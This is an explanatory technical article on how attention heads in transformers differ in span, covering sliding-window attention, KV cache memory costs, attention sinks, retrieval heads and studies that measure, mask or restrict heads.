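# Attention Span per Head in Transformers: Local Heads, Global Heads and the Cost of Uniform Windows

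## Attention heads, windows and the memory they use

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes its own weighted average over the tokens so far. A head's attention span is how far back in the sequence it attends. In trained models, some heads attend mostly to the last few tokens, while others draw on the whole input.

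A head's attention span affects how much memory the model uses. Under full attention, a head can read every earlier token, so the model has to keep data about all of them in memory while it generates text. Many designs therefore restrict heads to a window of recent tokens that moves along with the text. The simplest version is a uniform window, which is the same size for every head in every layer. It gives a head that only reads nearby tokens as much memory as a head that needs a sentence from the first page.

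### What one head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most language models still use. Each token enters a layer as a vector, which the head multiplies by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a memory addressed by content, where the query is a request, the keys are addresses, and the values are what the memory holds.

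To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token *j* and divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the vectors. The result is a score. Without the division, scores would grow with *d*, and training would slow down because the next step would put nearly all the weight on one token. That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the average of the values under these weights:

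$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_t \exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d} + M_{it})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by one more matrix.

The mask *M* determines which tokens the head can read. It is zero for a permitted token and minus infinity for a forbidden one, which gives the forbidden token an attention weight of zero. A causal mask forbids every token after *i*, since a model that predicts the next token must not see it. A window mask also forbids every token more than *w* − 1 places back, so the head can read only the last *w* tokens, including the current one. Attention with a window mask is called sliding-window attention.

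A window also removes the excluded tokens from the softmax denominator, which changes the weights of the tokens that remain. Suppose a head scores four tokens 4, 0, 1 and 2, with the current token last. Under the causal mask, their weights are 0.83, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.11. With a window of two tokens, the last two get 0.27 and 0.73. Each weight is 6.5 times larger, though the scores are the same, because the two tokens held only 15% of the original weight and now hold all of it. A window is therefore harmless to a head that already put nearly all its weight inside it, but it can badly distort one that did not.

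### Attention sinks

Real models also typically put a large weight on the first token, as in this example, and the weight usually has little to do with the token's meaning. An attention sink is an early token that receives much attention weight but contributes little content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that a token with a high weight is a sink only if its contribution is small by comparison.

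Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon and traced it to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere. It tends to go to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. When the researchers ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with a cache of only the last 1,024 tokens, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead gave 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

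The large weight on the first token adds little to a head's output because the value vector it multiplies is short. In Llama 3 8B, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than the average token's. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also took into account the direction of each value vector relative to the layer's output, and again found that first tokens with a large weight contribute very little. They also found that the sink's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, which damps the small, unwanted contributions that a head picks up from weak matches.

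*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that are dormant on most tokens, putting most of their weight on the start token and having almost no effect on the output. Raw attention weights make such a head appear to read the far end of the input, which can mislead anyone measuring attention spans. The share of attention going to the first token also depends on the model. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a comparison in which a learned gate on the attention output, which lets a head output nothing, cut this share from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate did not have that effect in their own models, which had about one million parameters.

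### KV heads and the KV cache

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each new token every head uses the keys and values of the earlier tokens it can attend to. Under a causal mask, these don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache.

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention in *GQA*. Each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values, called a KV head, so memory depends on the number of KV heads, not the number of query heads. They converted a large T5 model, an older encoder-decoder design, to eight KV heads per layer. Its average score over several summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks was 47.1, against 47.2 when each query head had its own keys and values, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. Many models have since adopted the method.

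For *L* layers, *H* KV heads per layer, vectors of length *d*, *b* bytes per number and *T* stored tokens, the cache takes

$$2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot d \cdot b \cdot T \ \text{bytes,}$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Take 32 layers, 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, which are two bytes each. One token then costs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. An input of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB. With a window of 4,096 tokens the cache stops growing at 0.5 GiB, one thirty-second as much.

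The original Mistral 7B, described by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) in *Mistral 7B*, has these dimensions and a 4,096-token window in every layer. Its cache is a rolling buffer, in which each new token overwrites the one that has just left the window. The next version has no window. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, ran the original on a 16 GB graphics card and found that its cache levelled off at 511.9 MiB and stayed there up to 64,000 tokens. The first LLaMA 7B, which has 32 KV heads per layer and no window, ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens.

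A window also reduces computation, though by a smaller factor than it reduces the cache. Under full attention, token *i* reads *i* tokens, so a head that processes *n* tokens makes about *n*²/2 reads. With a window it makes at most *n*·*w*. In the worked case, this cuts the reads per head from about 8.6 billion to 0.53 billion, a 16-fold reduction, while the cache shrinks 32-fold. Under full attention, computation grows quadratically with input length and the cache grows linearly. With a window, computation is proportional to *n*·*w* and the cache to *w*.

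The speed at which the chip can load the cache usually limits generation. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that attention over cached 16-bit numbers performs about one arithmetic operation per byte loaded, or eight if eight query heads share each KV head. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to load a byte. Users served at the same time can share each load of the model's weights, but every user has a separate cache. A window helps by capping the bytes loaded for each new token. In tests by Kannekanti and colleagues, Mistral took about 82 milliseconds per token at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Over the same range, Qwen2.5-7B, which has fewer KV heads but full attention, rose from 56 to 185 milliseconds. About half of Qwen's increase since 1,000 tokens came from the test software copying the entire cache at every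 step, so a better implementation would narrow the gap.

A model can still get information from text outside its attention window. A token in one layer can absorb information from *w* tokens back, and a token in the next layer can read that token, so the reach grows with depth. Jiang and colleagues put the theoretical span of Mistral 7B at about 131,000 tokens, which is 32 layers times a window of 4,096 tokens. This is the maximum distance information could travel if every layer passed it on, not a measure of how much of a distant detail would survive repeated averaging.

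### One budget, many divisions

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the windows to be equal. Xu, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *MSWA*, point out that the cost of windowed attention is proportional to the sum of the window sizes over all heads in all layers. In a model with shared keys and values, the sum that sets the memory runs over KV heads:

$$\text{cache} = 2 \cdot d \cdot b \cdot \sum_{\text{KV heads}} w_h \ \text{bytes}$$

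Two models whose KV heads have windows adding up to the same total need the same cache memory, however they divide that total among the heads. The KV head is the smallest unit to which a designer can usefully give its own window, because if one query head in a group needs old tokens, the cache must hold them for the whole group. *ConSA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses windows at that level.

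Researchers compare ways of dividing the cache among heads at a fixed density, which is the average number of cached tokens per head divided by the input length. *Mixture of Attention Spans* (2024) uses this measure. For example, if the input has 8,192 tokens and the density is 25%, the average window is 2,048 tokens. A uniform design gives every head that window. If 5% of the heads instead keep the whole input, they account for 0.05 × 8,192 ≈ 410 tokens of the average. Spreading the remaining 1,638 over the other 95% gives each of those heads about 1,725 tokens, 16% fewer than in the uniform design.

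| Heads that keep all 8,192 tokens | Window left for each other head |
|---|---|
| None | 2,048 |
| 5% | 1,725 |
| 10% | 1,365 |
| 20% | 512 |
| 25% | 0 |

The first few long heads add little memory, but memory use rises quickly as more are added. By the count above, the 5% division takes about 7% fewer reads than the uniform one, so computation is not an obstacle.

The tradeoff changes with longer inputs because a full-attention head's memory keeps growing with input length. The 32-layer model has 256 KV heads, and at 131,072 tokens each uses 64 MiB with full attention or 2 MiB with a 4,096-token window. Giving 13 heads (about 5%) full attention and the other 243 the window takes roughly 1.3 GiB. That is more than twice the memory needed when every head uses the window, but about a twelfth of the memory needed when every head uses full attention.

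Long spans help only if they go to heads that use them. A head that attends only to the last ten tokens gains nothing from a full span, so the question is which heads need a long one.

### How researchers test the result

One of the three kinds of test that recur in the evidence is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the researcher plants one fact at a chosen depth in a long text and asks the model for it. The passkey version that Kannekanti and colleagues ran hides a five-digit number in repeated filler sentences, and the model passes if the first number it writes is correct. Because the researcher controls the depth, the test can show at what distance a model loses access to the text. The test is easy, however. Rizwan and colleagues note that strong models saturate it, and recovering one odd string from monotonous filler is poor evidence that a model can use a long document.

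In key-value retrieval tests, the filler resembles the target. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gives the model a list of pairs of long random identifiers and asks it to return the partner of a given one. (These keys and values are text in the input, not the key and value vectors inside an attention head.) The other pairs serve as distractors, and adding more of them lengthens the input. The strings are meaningless, so the model cannot answer from what it learned in training (*Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025).

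Perplexity needs no question at all. The model reads ordinary text, and the researcher records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5.4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, many of which can be predicted from nearby text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on text far back, and a window cuts the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.001. The model has in effect lost the ability to retrieve distant information, yet perplexity rises by only 0.7%, from 5.40 to about 5.44.

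## Measuring and removing local and global heads

To find out which heads need a long span, researchers either record the attention weights while a model processes text or disable heads and check what the model can no longer do. Recording weights takes little compute and covers every head at once, but a large weight on a distant token does not prove that the head got useful information from it. Disabling a head shows whether the model depends on it, though only for the task being tested.

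### Three measures of span

Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that a head gives token *j* when it updates token *i*. Three numbers summarise how far back the head attends:

$$\text{peak}_i = i - \arg\max_{j}\, \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \text{centre}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(i-j), \qquad \text{share}_i(w) = \sum_{j > i-w} \alpha_{ij}$$

The peak distance is the distance back to the token with the largest weight. The centre of mass is the average distance to all tokens, weighted by attention. The share in the window is the fraction of the weight on the last *w* tokens. Averaging any of these over many tokens and texts gives one number per head. In the earlier four-token example, where the weights were 0.83, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.11, the peak distance is 3, the centre of mass is about 2.6 and the last two tokens hold 15% of the weight.

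Attention sinks distort all three measures of a head's span. Suppose a head at the end of a 10,000-token input puts 90% of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the last ten. Its peak distance is 9,999, its centre of mass is about 9,000 tokens back, and a window of 1,024 tokens holds only 10% of its weight, so the head looks global. Yet if the first token is a sink with a very short value vector, nearly all of the head's output comes from the last ten tokens. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights moves the centre of mass to 4.5 tokens back.

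Averaging can cause the opposite mistake. A head might attend about five tokens back for 999 tokens out of 1,000, and put all its weight on a name 5,000 tokens back for the remaining one. Its average centre of mass is then about 10 tokens back, and 99.9% of its weight falls in a 1,024-token window. The head looks local by both measures, but answering a question may depend on the one token that attends far back.

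Two heads with the same centre of mass can also be affected differently by a window. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a token 500 places back, while another puts 95% on the current token and 5% on a token 10,000 places back. Both have a centre of mass of 500, but a 1,024-token window leaves the first head unchanged and cuts off the second head's distant token.

In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures predict which heads can do without distant tokens. They ranked the heads of Qwen3 models from most to least local, restricted the most local ones to the last 1,024 tokens, and tested the models without further training. Heads that shared keys and values got the same treatment. With full attention, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 99.1 over six needle-in-a-haystack tests with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

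| Heads restricted to 1,024 tokens | Ranked by share in window | Ranked by peak distance | Ranked by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.8 | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| 50% | 84.4 | 67.6 | 82.4 |
| 75% | 22.6 | 13.0 | 64.9 |
| 87.5% | 13.2 | 12.1 | 33.9 |

For the copying column, the researchers repeated a block of random tokens four times and measured how much weight each head put on the previous copy of the current token and on the token after that copy. Simple weight measures are enough to choose the first quarter of the heads to restrict in this model. In the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), ranking by peak distance failed even for the first quarter, scoring 22.9 against 92.7 with full attention. When most heads must be restricted, the copying test is a much better guide. One likely reason is that it counts only the weight on matching tokens, so a sink cannot make a head look global.

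### Fixed local patterns in translation

An early study of span per head used translation models, which have an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. Both use self-attention, in which a head attends to tokens in its own sequence. The decoder also uses cross-attention to attend to the encoder's output.

In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained a small English–German model with two heads in each of its five layers and found the position of each head's largest attention weight. Most of these peaks were close to the current position, and both heads in the first encoder layer peaked within one or two tokens of it. The decoder's heads varied more, but most were also local on average.

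The researchers then tested whether the model needed to learn these patterns. They replaced the learned weights of every self-attention head with a fixed Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one token, centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. In every sentence, the central token gets a weight of 0.40, the tokens on either side get 0.24 each, and the tokens two away get 0.05 each. They trained the altered models from scratch and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

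| Dataset | All attention learned | Fixed self-attention | Fixed self-attention and cross-attention | Fixed self-attention, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–German, large | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French, large | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixed self-attention barely lowered scores on the small datasets and lowered them by up to 1.2 points on the largest. Cutting the bell curve down to three tokens barely changed the result. Removing self-attention altogether lowered the English–Romanian score from 33.0 to 27.0, so the models needed information from nearby tokens but hardly needed to select which of those tokens to attend to.

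The exceptions involved the distance between words. One test measured whether the model preferred a correct translation to one with a deliberate error. On subject-verb agreement, accuracy was 87.5% with learned attention and 85.8% with fixed self-attention, and the gap grew with the distance between the subject and verb. You et al. also sorted sentences by how often the learned heads peaked at least two tokens away from the current one. The model with fixed self-attention did better than the learned model on sentences where such peaks were rare.

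These results do not carry over directly to language models. The sentences averaged fewer than 30 tokens, so "distant" meant a few words away. The models could also adapt during training, and You and colleagues found that the fixed version relied more heavily on its feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The biggest difference is that these models could not do without cross-attention, which a typical language model lacks. Its instructions, source text and output form one sequence, so self-attention heads have to retrieve the distant information that cross-attention supplied in the 2020 models.

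In newer measurements of a much larger model, most of the attention weight outside sinks also stays nearby. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of a Mistral-7B model as it processed 2,048-token passages from four novels. About 60% of all weight fell on sinks. Of the rest, 52.5% went to the current token or the 64 before it, 18.4% to content words further back, and 17.3% to distant function tokens such as articles and commas. Most of the remainder went to copying and to structural tokens such as sentence starts.

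The weight on distant function words seems to do little. Oskin built simple rules that predict the next word from whatever the heads attend to, and the rule based on distant function words did worse than rules that used no attention. The most useful rule was based on distant content and relied on 16 heads, mostly in the middle layers, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to it. Copying the word that followed the chosen occurrence improved the prediction by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for always copying the word after the latest occurrence. These heads were therefore choosing among the earlier occurrences, sometimes picking one hundreds of tokens back.

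### Heads that agree on the tokens

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxyAttn* that heads attend to much the same tokens and differ mainly in how many of them they use, whereas the evidence so far suggests that heads differ mainly in where they look. They gave Llama-3.1-8B needle tests of about 8,000 tokens. For each pair of heads in a layer, they took the 1,024 tokens that one head weighted most and added up the weight that the other head gave them. The totals were high outside the first layer. They stayed substantial after the researchers removed the sink tokens and rescaled the weights, so shared sinks do not explain the agreement.

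Wang and colleagues used this to skip computation. Their method divides the input into blocks and uses a single averaged head to rank them for all 32 heads of a layer. Each head reads as many of the top-ranked blocks as it needs to cover 95% of its attention weight, which the method estimates from the last block of the input. On RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.2 with about 69% of the attention computation skipped, versus 89.5 with full attention. A Qwen2.5 model needed about four averaged heads per layer and scored 87.3, versus 87.9 with full attention. When every head got the same number of blocks, scores fell faster as the researchers skipped more computation, which supports the view that heads differ in how many tokens they use.

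The test covers only the processing of the prompt, because every head had full attention while the model generated its answer. A needle test also makes agreement more likely, since only one sentence matters. Even so, the finding complicates a split into local and global heads, because how many tokens a head uses is separate from how far away they are. A head that copies a fact from page one may put nearly all its weight on a single distant token, which makes it both narrow and global. A window suits a head that uses few tokens only if those tokens are recent.

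Ghaddar and colleagues also ranked heads by the number of blocks that the ProxyAttn method would give them and applied the window to the heads that needed the fewest. With 75% of heads restricted, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 31.6, about half its score when they ranked heads by copying.

### Retrieval heads

To show that particular heads fetch distant information, researchers need a measure tied to a task and a way to remove the heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, supplied both. Their retrieval score measures how often a head attends to exactly the token that the model is about to copy:

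1. Run a needle-in-a-haystack test with a planted answer, the needle, that the model cannot know from training.
2. Let the model write its answer one token at a time.
3. For each token it writes, find the input token to which the head gives its largest weight.
4. Count the token as copied by that head if the input token lies inside the needle and is the same as the token just written.
5. Divide the number of copied tokens by the length of the needle, and average over many tests.

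If the needle has ten tokens and a head's largest weight falls on the correct token for three of them, the head scores 0.3 in that test. The researchers ran about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

They tested models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), including Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only part of its network for each token. In each model, between 3% and 6% of heads passed the threshold, 45% to 73% scored exactly zero, and the rest copied occasionally. Some of the strongest heads were active in every context, 12 of them in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B and 36 in a long-context Yi-6B.

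The same heads still do retrieval after further training. Retrieval scores in a base model and its descendants correlated above 0.8, whether the later training had extended the model's context, turned it into a chatbot or converted it to a mixture of experts. Llama 2 7B already had its retrieval heads when it could handle only 4,000 tokens, so training it on longer inputs mostly reused them. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, unsurprisingly, because nothing makes the fifth head of a layer in one model correspond to the fifth head in another.

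Next, Wu and colleagues masked heads, removing their contribution to the model's output. Masking the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, models recovered part of the needle but left out a detail. With more heads masked, they wrote fluent but false sentences. When an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as they do when they find nothing relevant.

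The effect also appeared in more realistic tasks. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads cut its score by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also hurt the model's step-by-step reasoning, because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps. When the model answered the same problems directly, masking either group of heads made little difference.

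Later studies support the basic finding and show the score's limits. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that a small fraction of heads again accounts for most of the retrieval score in models that process both images and text. Masking these heads both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote did more damage than masking them only during writing. Masking the top 1% of heads left much of the retrieval ability intact, while masking the top 10% made the output repetitive, which suggests that the larger set included heads with other jobs.

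The score also counts only word-for-word copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that find relevant text in order to paraphrase it or reason about it. Such heads may matter mostly at short range, at least in the models that Oskin tested with full attention. When a question shared a word with the passage that answered it, Mistral-7B found the passage about nine times in ten at a distance of 32,000 tokens. When the question described the thing without using the same word, models also succeeded about nine times in ten at 1,000 tokens, but at most 16% of the time at 32,000 or 128,000, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

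### Training with masked retrieval heads

If retrieval heads matter for long inputs, the answers a model gives without them should be worse in a way that is useful for training. Ma and Okazaki tested this in *From Interpretability to Performance* (January 2026). They had a model answer a set of ordinary user requests, first intact and then with its retrieval heads masked, and trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the masked copy. They masked 4% to 10% of the heads, depending on the model. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, but the researchers tested the trained models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

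On HELMET, a benchmark that includes question answering, summarisation and writing with citations, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at the longest input. In control experiments, it reached 47.2 when the worse answers came from masking an equal number of heads other than retrieval heads, and 47.5 when they came from a smaller model. So about a third of the gain came from training on any contrast of this kind, and the rest, roughly 1.5 points, depended on masking retrieval heads in particular. The largest relative improvements were in citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, and in ranking passages by relevance, from 13.7 to 18.2.

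Llama's retrieval heads also became stronger. The masked heads gained an average of 0.051 in retrieval score and the others 0.001.

The gains were smaller in other models. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.7 to 45.6 at 128,000 tokens, but a control that masked random heads did slightly better, at 45.9. Ma and Okazaki link the difference to how concentrated retrieval is in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B a few heads have high scores, so masking 40 heads badly damages the answers. In Qwen3-8B retrieval is spread more evenly, and the remaining heads can partly compensate even when 79 are masked. This comparison covers only a few models, but it matters for attention windows because a small group of heads that can do all the distant reading is harder to find when more heads share in retrieval.

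### Pruning heads by centre of mass

Wu and colleagues chose which heads to remove by their behaviour in a retrieval task. Jeon and Ham (November 2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, chose them by centre of mass and checked whether that measure predicts what the model loses. They studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. These models can attend to text on both sides of a blank, so the researchers measured distance in both directions and averaged it over all the steps.

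Heads differed widely in their centre of mass, but their ranking hardly changed from one text to another. Over 700 texts, the average rank correlation between two texts was 0.94, where 1 means identical order. All the texts came from one template, so the ranking may be less stable across different kinds of writing. Separately, the researchers chose the heads for their own method, described below, using mathematics problems, code or long documents, and the method worked about equally well with each.

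Each text described fictional clients and projects and had a blank in the middle to be filled with, for example, the codename of a client's project. One sentence before the blank linked the client to the project, and one after it gave the codename. These two sentences were about 5 to 300 tokens from the blank, with distracting sentences about other clients in between. The basic 8-billion-parameter model, LLaDA-8B, became less accurate as this distance grew.

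Jeon and Ham then pruned a quarter of the heads in every layer by setting their outputs to zero, choosing either those with the largest centre of mass or those with the smallest. Removing the global heads did much more harm than removing the local ones, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further away. Two other diffusion models showed the same trends. When the researchers removed global heads from one layer at a time, the damage depended heavily on the layer.

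The result shows that centre of mass helps identify which heads handle distant evidence, despite its weakness with sinks. It does not show what would happen with a window of several thousand tokens, since all the evidence lay within about 300 tokens. It may also transfer poorly to ordinary language models, which have access to every token before the one they are predicting, whereas in a diffusion model many of the tokens around a blank are still blank.

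Jeon and Ham also tried strengthening global heads instead of removing them. In the layers where pruning had done the most damage, they amplified the part of each global head's output that a combination of the local heads' outputs could not reproduce. LLaDA-8B's average score on RULER rose from 26.2 to 29.5, while strengthening the local heads in the same way gave 26.0. On Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary language model, the gains were small and inconsistent.

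### What each method can show

Attention weights show which positions a head usually attends to. They are useful for choosing candidate heads and for comparing all the heads of a model, but they cannot distinguish a token that a head uses from an attention sink, and averaging them hides tokens that the head uses only rarely. Correcting for the length of the value vectors or leaving out known sinks solves part of the problem.

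Masking and pruning are two names for deleting a head's contribution. A drop in performance shows that the trained model was relying on that head, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. If two heads copy the same token, for example, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both causes a failure. Random masking can look harmless because of this redundancy, and also because a needle-in-a-haystack test leaves most of a model's abilities untested. A head that seems unnecessary on such a test may be important for following a plot.

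Masking a head is also a harsher change than restricting it to a window, because a windowed head can still attend to nearby words. If a head attends mostly to the previous word and occasionally to a distant name, masking it damages both functions, so the result overstates how much a window would reduce the model's performance. The only direct test is to restrict the head and measure the model again, as Ghaddar and colleagues did.

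Replacing a head's pattern and training from scratch, as in the 2020 translation study, shows what a model can learn to do without. This can be much more than an already trained model can lose.

### Two types or a continuum

The best way to divide a memory budget among attention heads depends on whether local and global heads are two distinct types. If they are, a designer needs to sort the heads only once and can give each type its own window. If heads form a continuum, any cut-off between local and global is a compromise, and the best cut-off depends on the budget.

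Retrieval scores are the best evidence that heads fall into two types. A few heads score high, about half or more score zero, and removing the top 5% severely impairs retrieval. But in the 2024 study, 25% to 52% of heads scored above zero and below 0.1, so the 0.1 threshold does not separate two distinct groups. Ma and Okazaki lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3 after trying different values. A head that scores zero is not necessarily local, since it may read distant text without copying from it.

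Heads look more like a continuum when measured by attention weight. Oskin grouped each head's weight by type of reading and found that 191 of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B were almost purely local, 674 combined local reading with distant content and distant function words, and 159 combined two kinds of reading. Distant means more than 64 tokens back, but the passages were only 2,048 tokens long, so a 4,096-token window would have covered everything these heads read. Oskin also did not disable any heads, and the model may not use every kind of reading that a head puts weight on.

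Which heads can safely take a window also depends on how many heads are restricted. Ghaddar and colleagues searched four Qwen3 models for the best set of heads to restrict, with separate searches for 25% and 50% of heads. Between 26% and 30% of the heads in the smaller set were missing from the larger one, which would have contained them all if heads had a fixed order from local to global. For two unrelated sets, 50% would have been missing, so there is some order, but it is loose. Part of the turnover may be noise, because the search could try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Part of it probably arises because restricting some heads leaves others, previously dispensable, as the only ones that can still read distant tokens.

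Methods differ in how finely they divide heads by attention span. DuoAttention (2024) sorts heads into two groups, one with a window and one without, whereas *Mixture of Attention Spans* allows several window sizes. The 2019 paper on adaptive attention span contrasted a local head, which read recent tokens, with a global head, which read the whole input. Chen and colleagues later reported a range of attention patterns in *ConSA*.

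The evidence fits a continuum better than two types, with one qualification. At least in some models, copying a specific fact from far away is concentrated in a small group of heads, and cutting those heads off does disproportionate damage. Most other heads differ by degree, and many attend to both nearby and distant tokens in varying amounts. A two-way split can therefore work well when the budget is large enough to spare every head that copies from a distance. With a tighter budget, the choice is among heads that all attend to distant tokens to some extent, and no ranking made in advance is reliable for them.

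## Why heads come to differ

Every head in a layer receives the same token vectors and has matrices of the same shape, but after training some heads can contribute much more than others. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head of a pretrained language model raised the score of the correct answer in a long-context retrieval task. In a given layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many were nearly inactive. Since the input is the same, the difference must come from the matrices, which start from different random values and then change during training.

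Researchers have proposed several reasons why training makes heads differ. Some are supported by experiments, some by derivations in simplified models, and some are still conjecture.

### Most predictions need only nearby text

One possible cause is the text itself. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on six collections of documents, including news articles, government reports and book chapters. For each token that a model predicted correctly, they hid all but the last 32 tokens of the input, then lengthened the visible part until the model again ranked the correct token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up.

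The last 96 tokens were enough for 75–80% of predictions, even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The remaining predictions form a long tail. In the long documents, the number of predictions fell by a factor of about three to four with each doubling of the required length.

This method probably overstates how local text is. It counts only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, which leaves out distant dependencies that the model missed. It also ignores other words to which the model gave high probability. When Vakilian and colleagues measured how much context was needed to reproduce the model's whole probability distribution, the results shifted towards longer contexts. Under a strict criterion, many predictions in the shorter documents needed nearly the entire input.

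Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured code length, the logarithm of perplexity, on every token, including the ones the models got wrong. Claude Shannon, who estimated the predictability of English from human guesses, thought the benefit of extra context levelled off at about 100 characters. On web text, code length kept falling as context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poetry it seemed to level off.

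The researchers also measured how much one character reveals about another without using a model. The dependence was strong within 5 to 10 characters. Beyond that, the dependence in web text was weak, but it fell by only about a quarter with a tenfold increase in distance.

The next word may depend directly on a distant token, as when a text repeats a name, or the token may be one of many clues to something that holds throughout the document, such as its topic. Scheibner and colleagues consider both explanations. To predict a repeated name, a model needs a head that can find one particular token, but it may be able to infer the topic from whichever tokens are in the window.

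Both studies measured text and neither looked at individual heads, so the idea that the mix of near and far dependencies causes heads to specialise is a conjecture. It is also incomplete, since each head could in principle attend to both near and far tokens. A plausible reason for dividing the work is that each head's weights must sum to one, so any weight a head puts on the previous word is unavailable for a name 3,000 tokens back, whereas a second head has its own weights to put on that name.

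### A local head that serves a global one

The best-understood division of labour is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 models over the course of training. Suppose a story has "Mrs" at position 10, "Dursley" at position 11 and "Mrs" again at position 5,010, treating each word as one token:

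1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 11 attends one token back and copies information about "Mrs" into the vector for "Dursley". That vector now records both the word and the word before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5,010 forms a query that matches keys of tokens that came after "Mrs". Position 11 matches.
3. The induction head puts most of its weight on position 11 and copies "Dursley" from there, which makes "Dursley" a more likely next word.

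The previous-token head looked back one token, while the induction head looked back 4,999. A two-token window would make the induction head useless without affecting the previous-token head. The circuit also needs two layers, because a key in the first layer depends only on its own token and position and so contains no information about the token before it.

Olsson and colleagues tested this with an altered architecture in which each key is a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. This builds the previous-token head's function into the keys. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from extra context. With mixed keys, one-layer models learned to use the extra context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training than ordinary models of the same depth.

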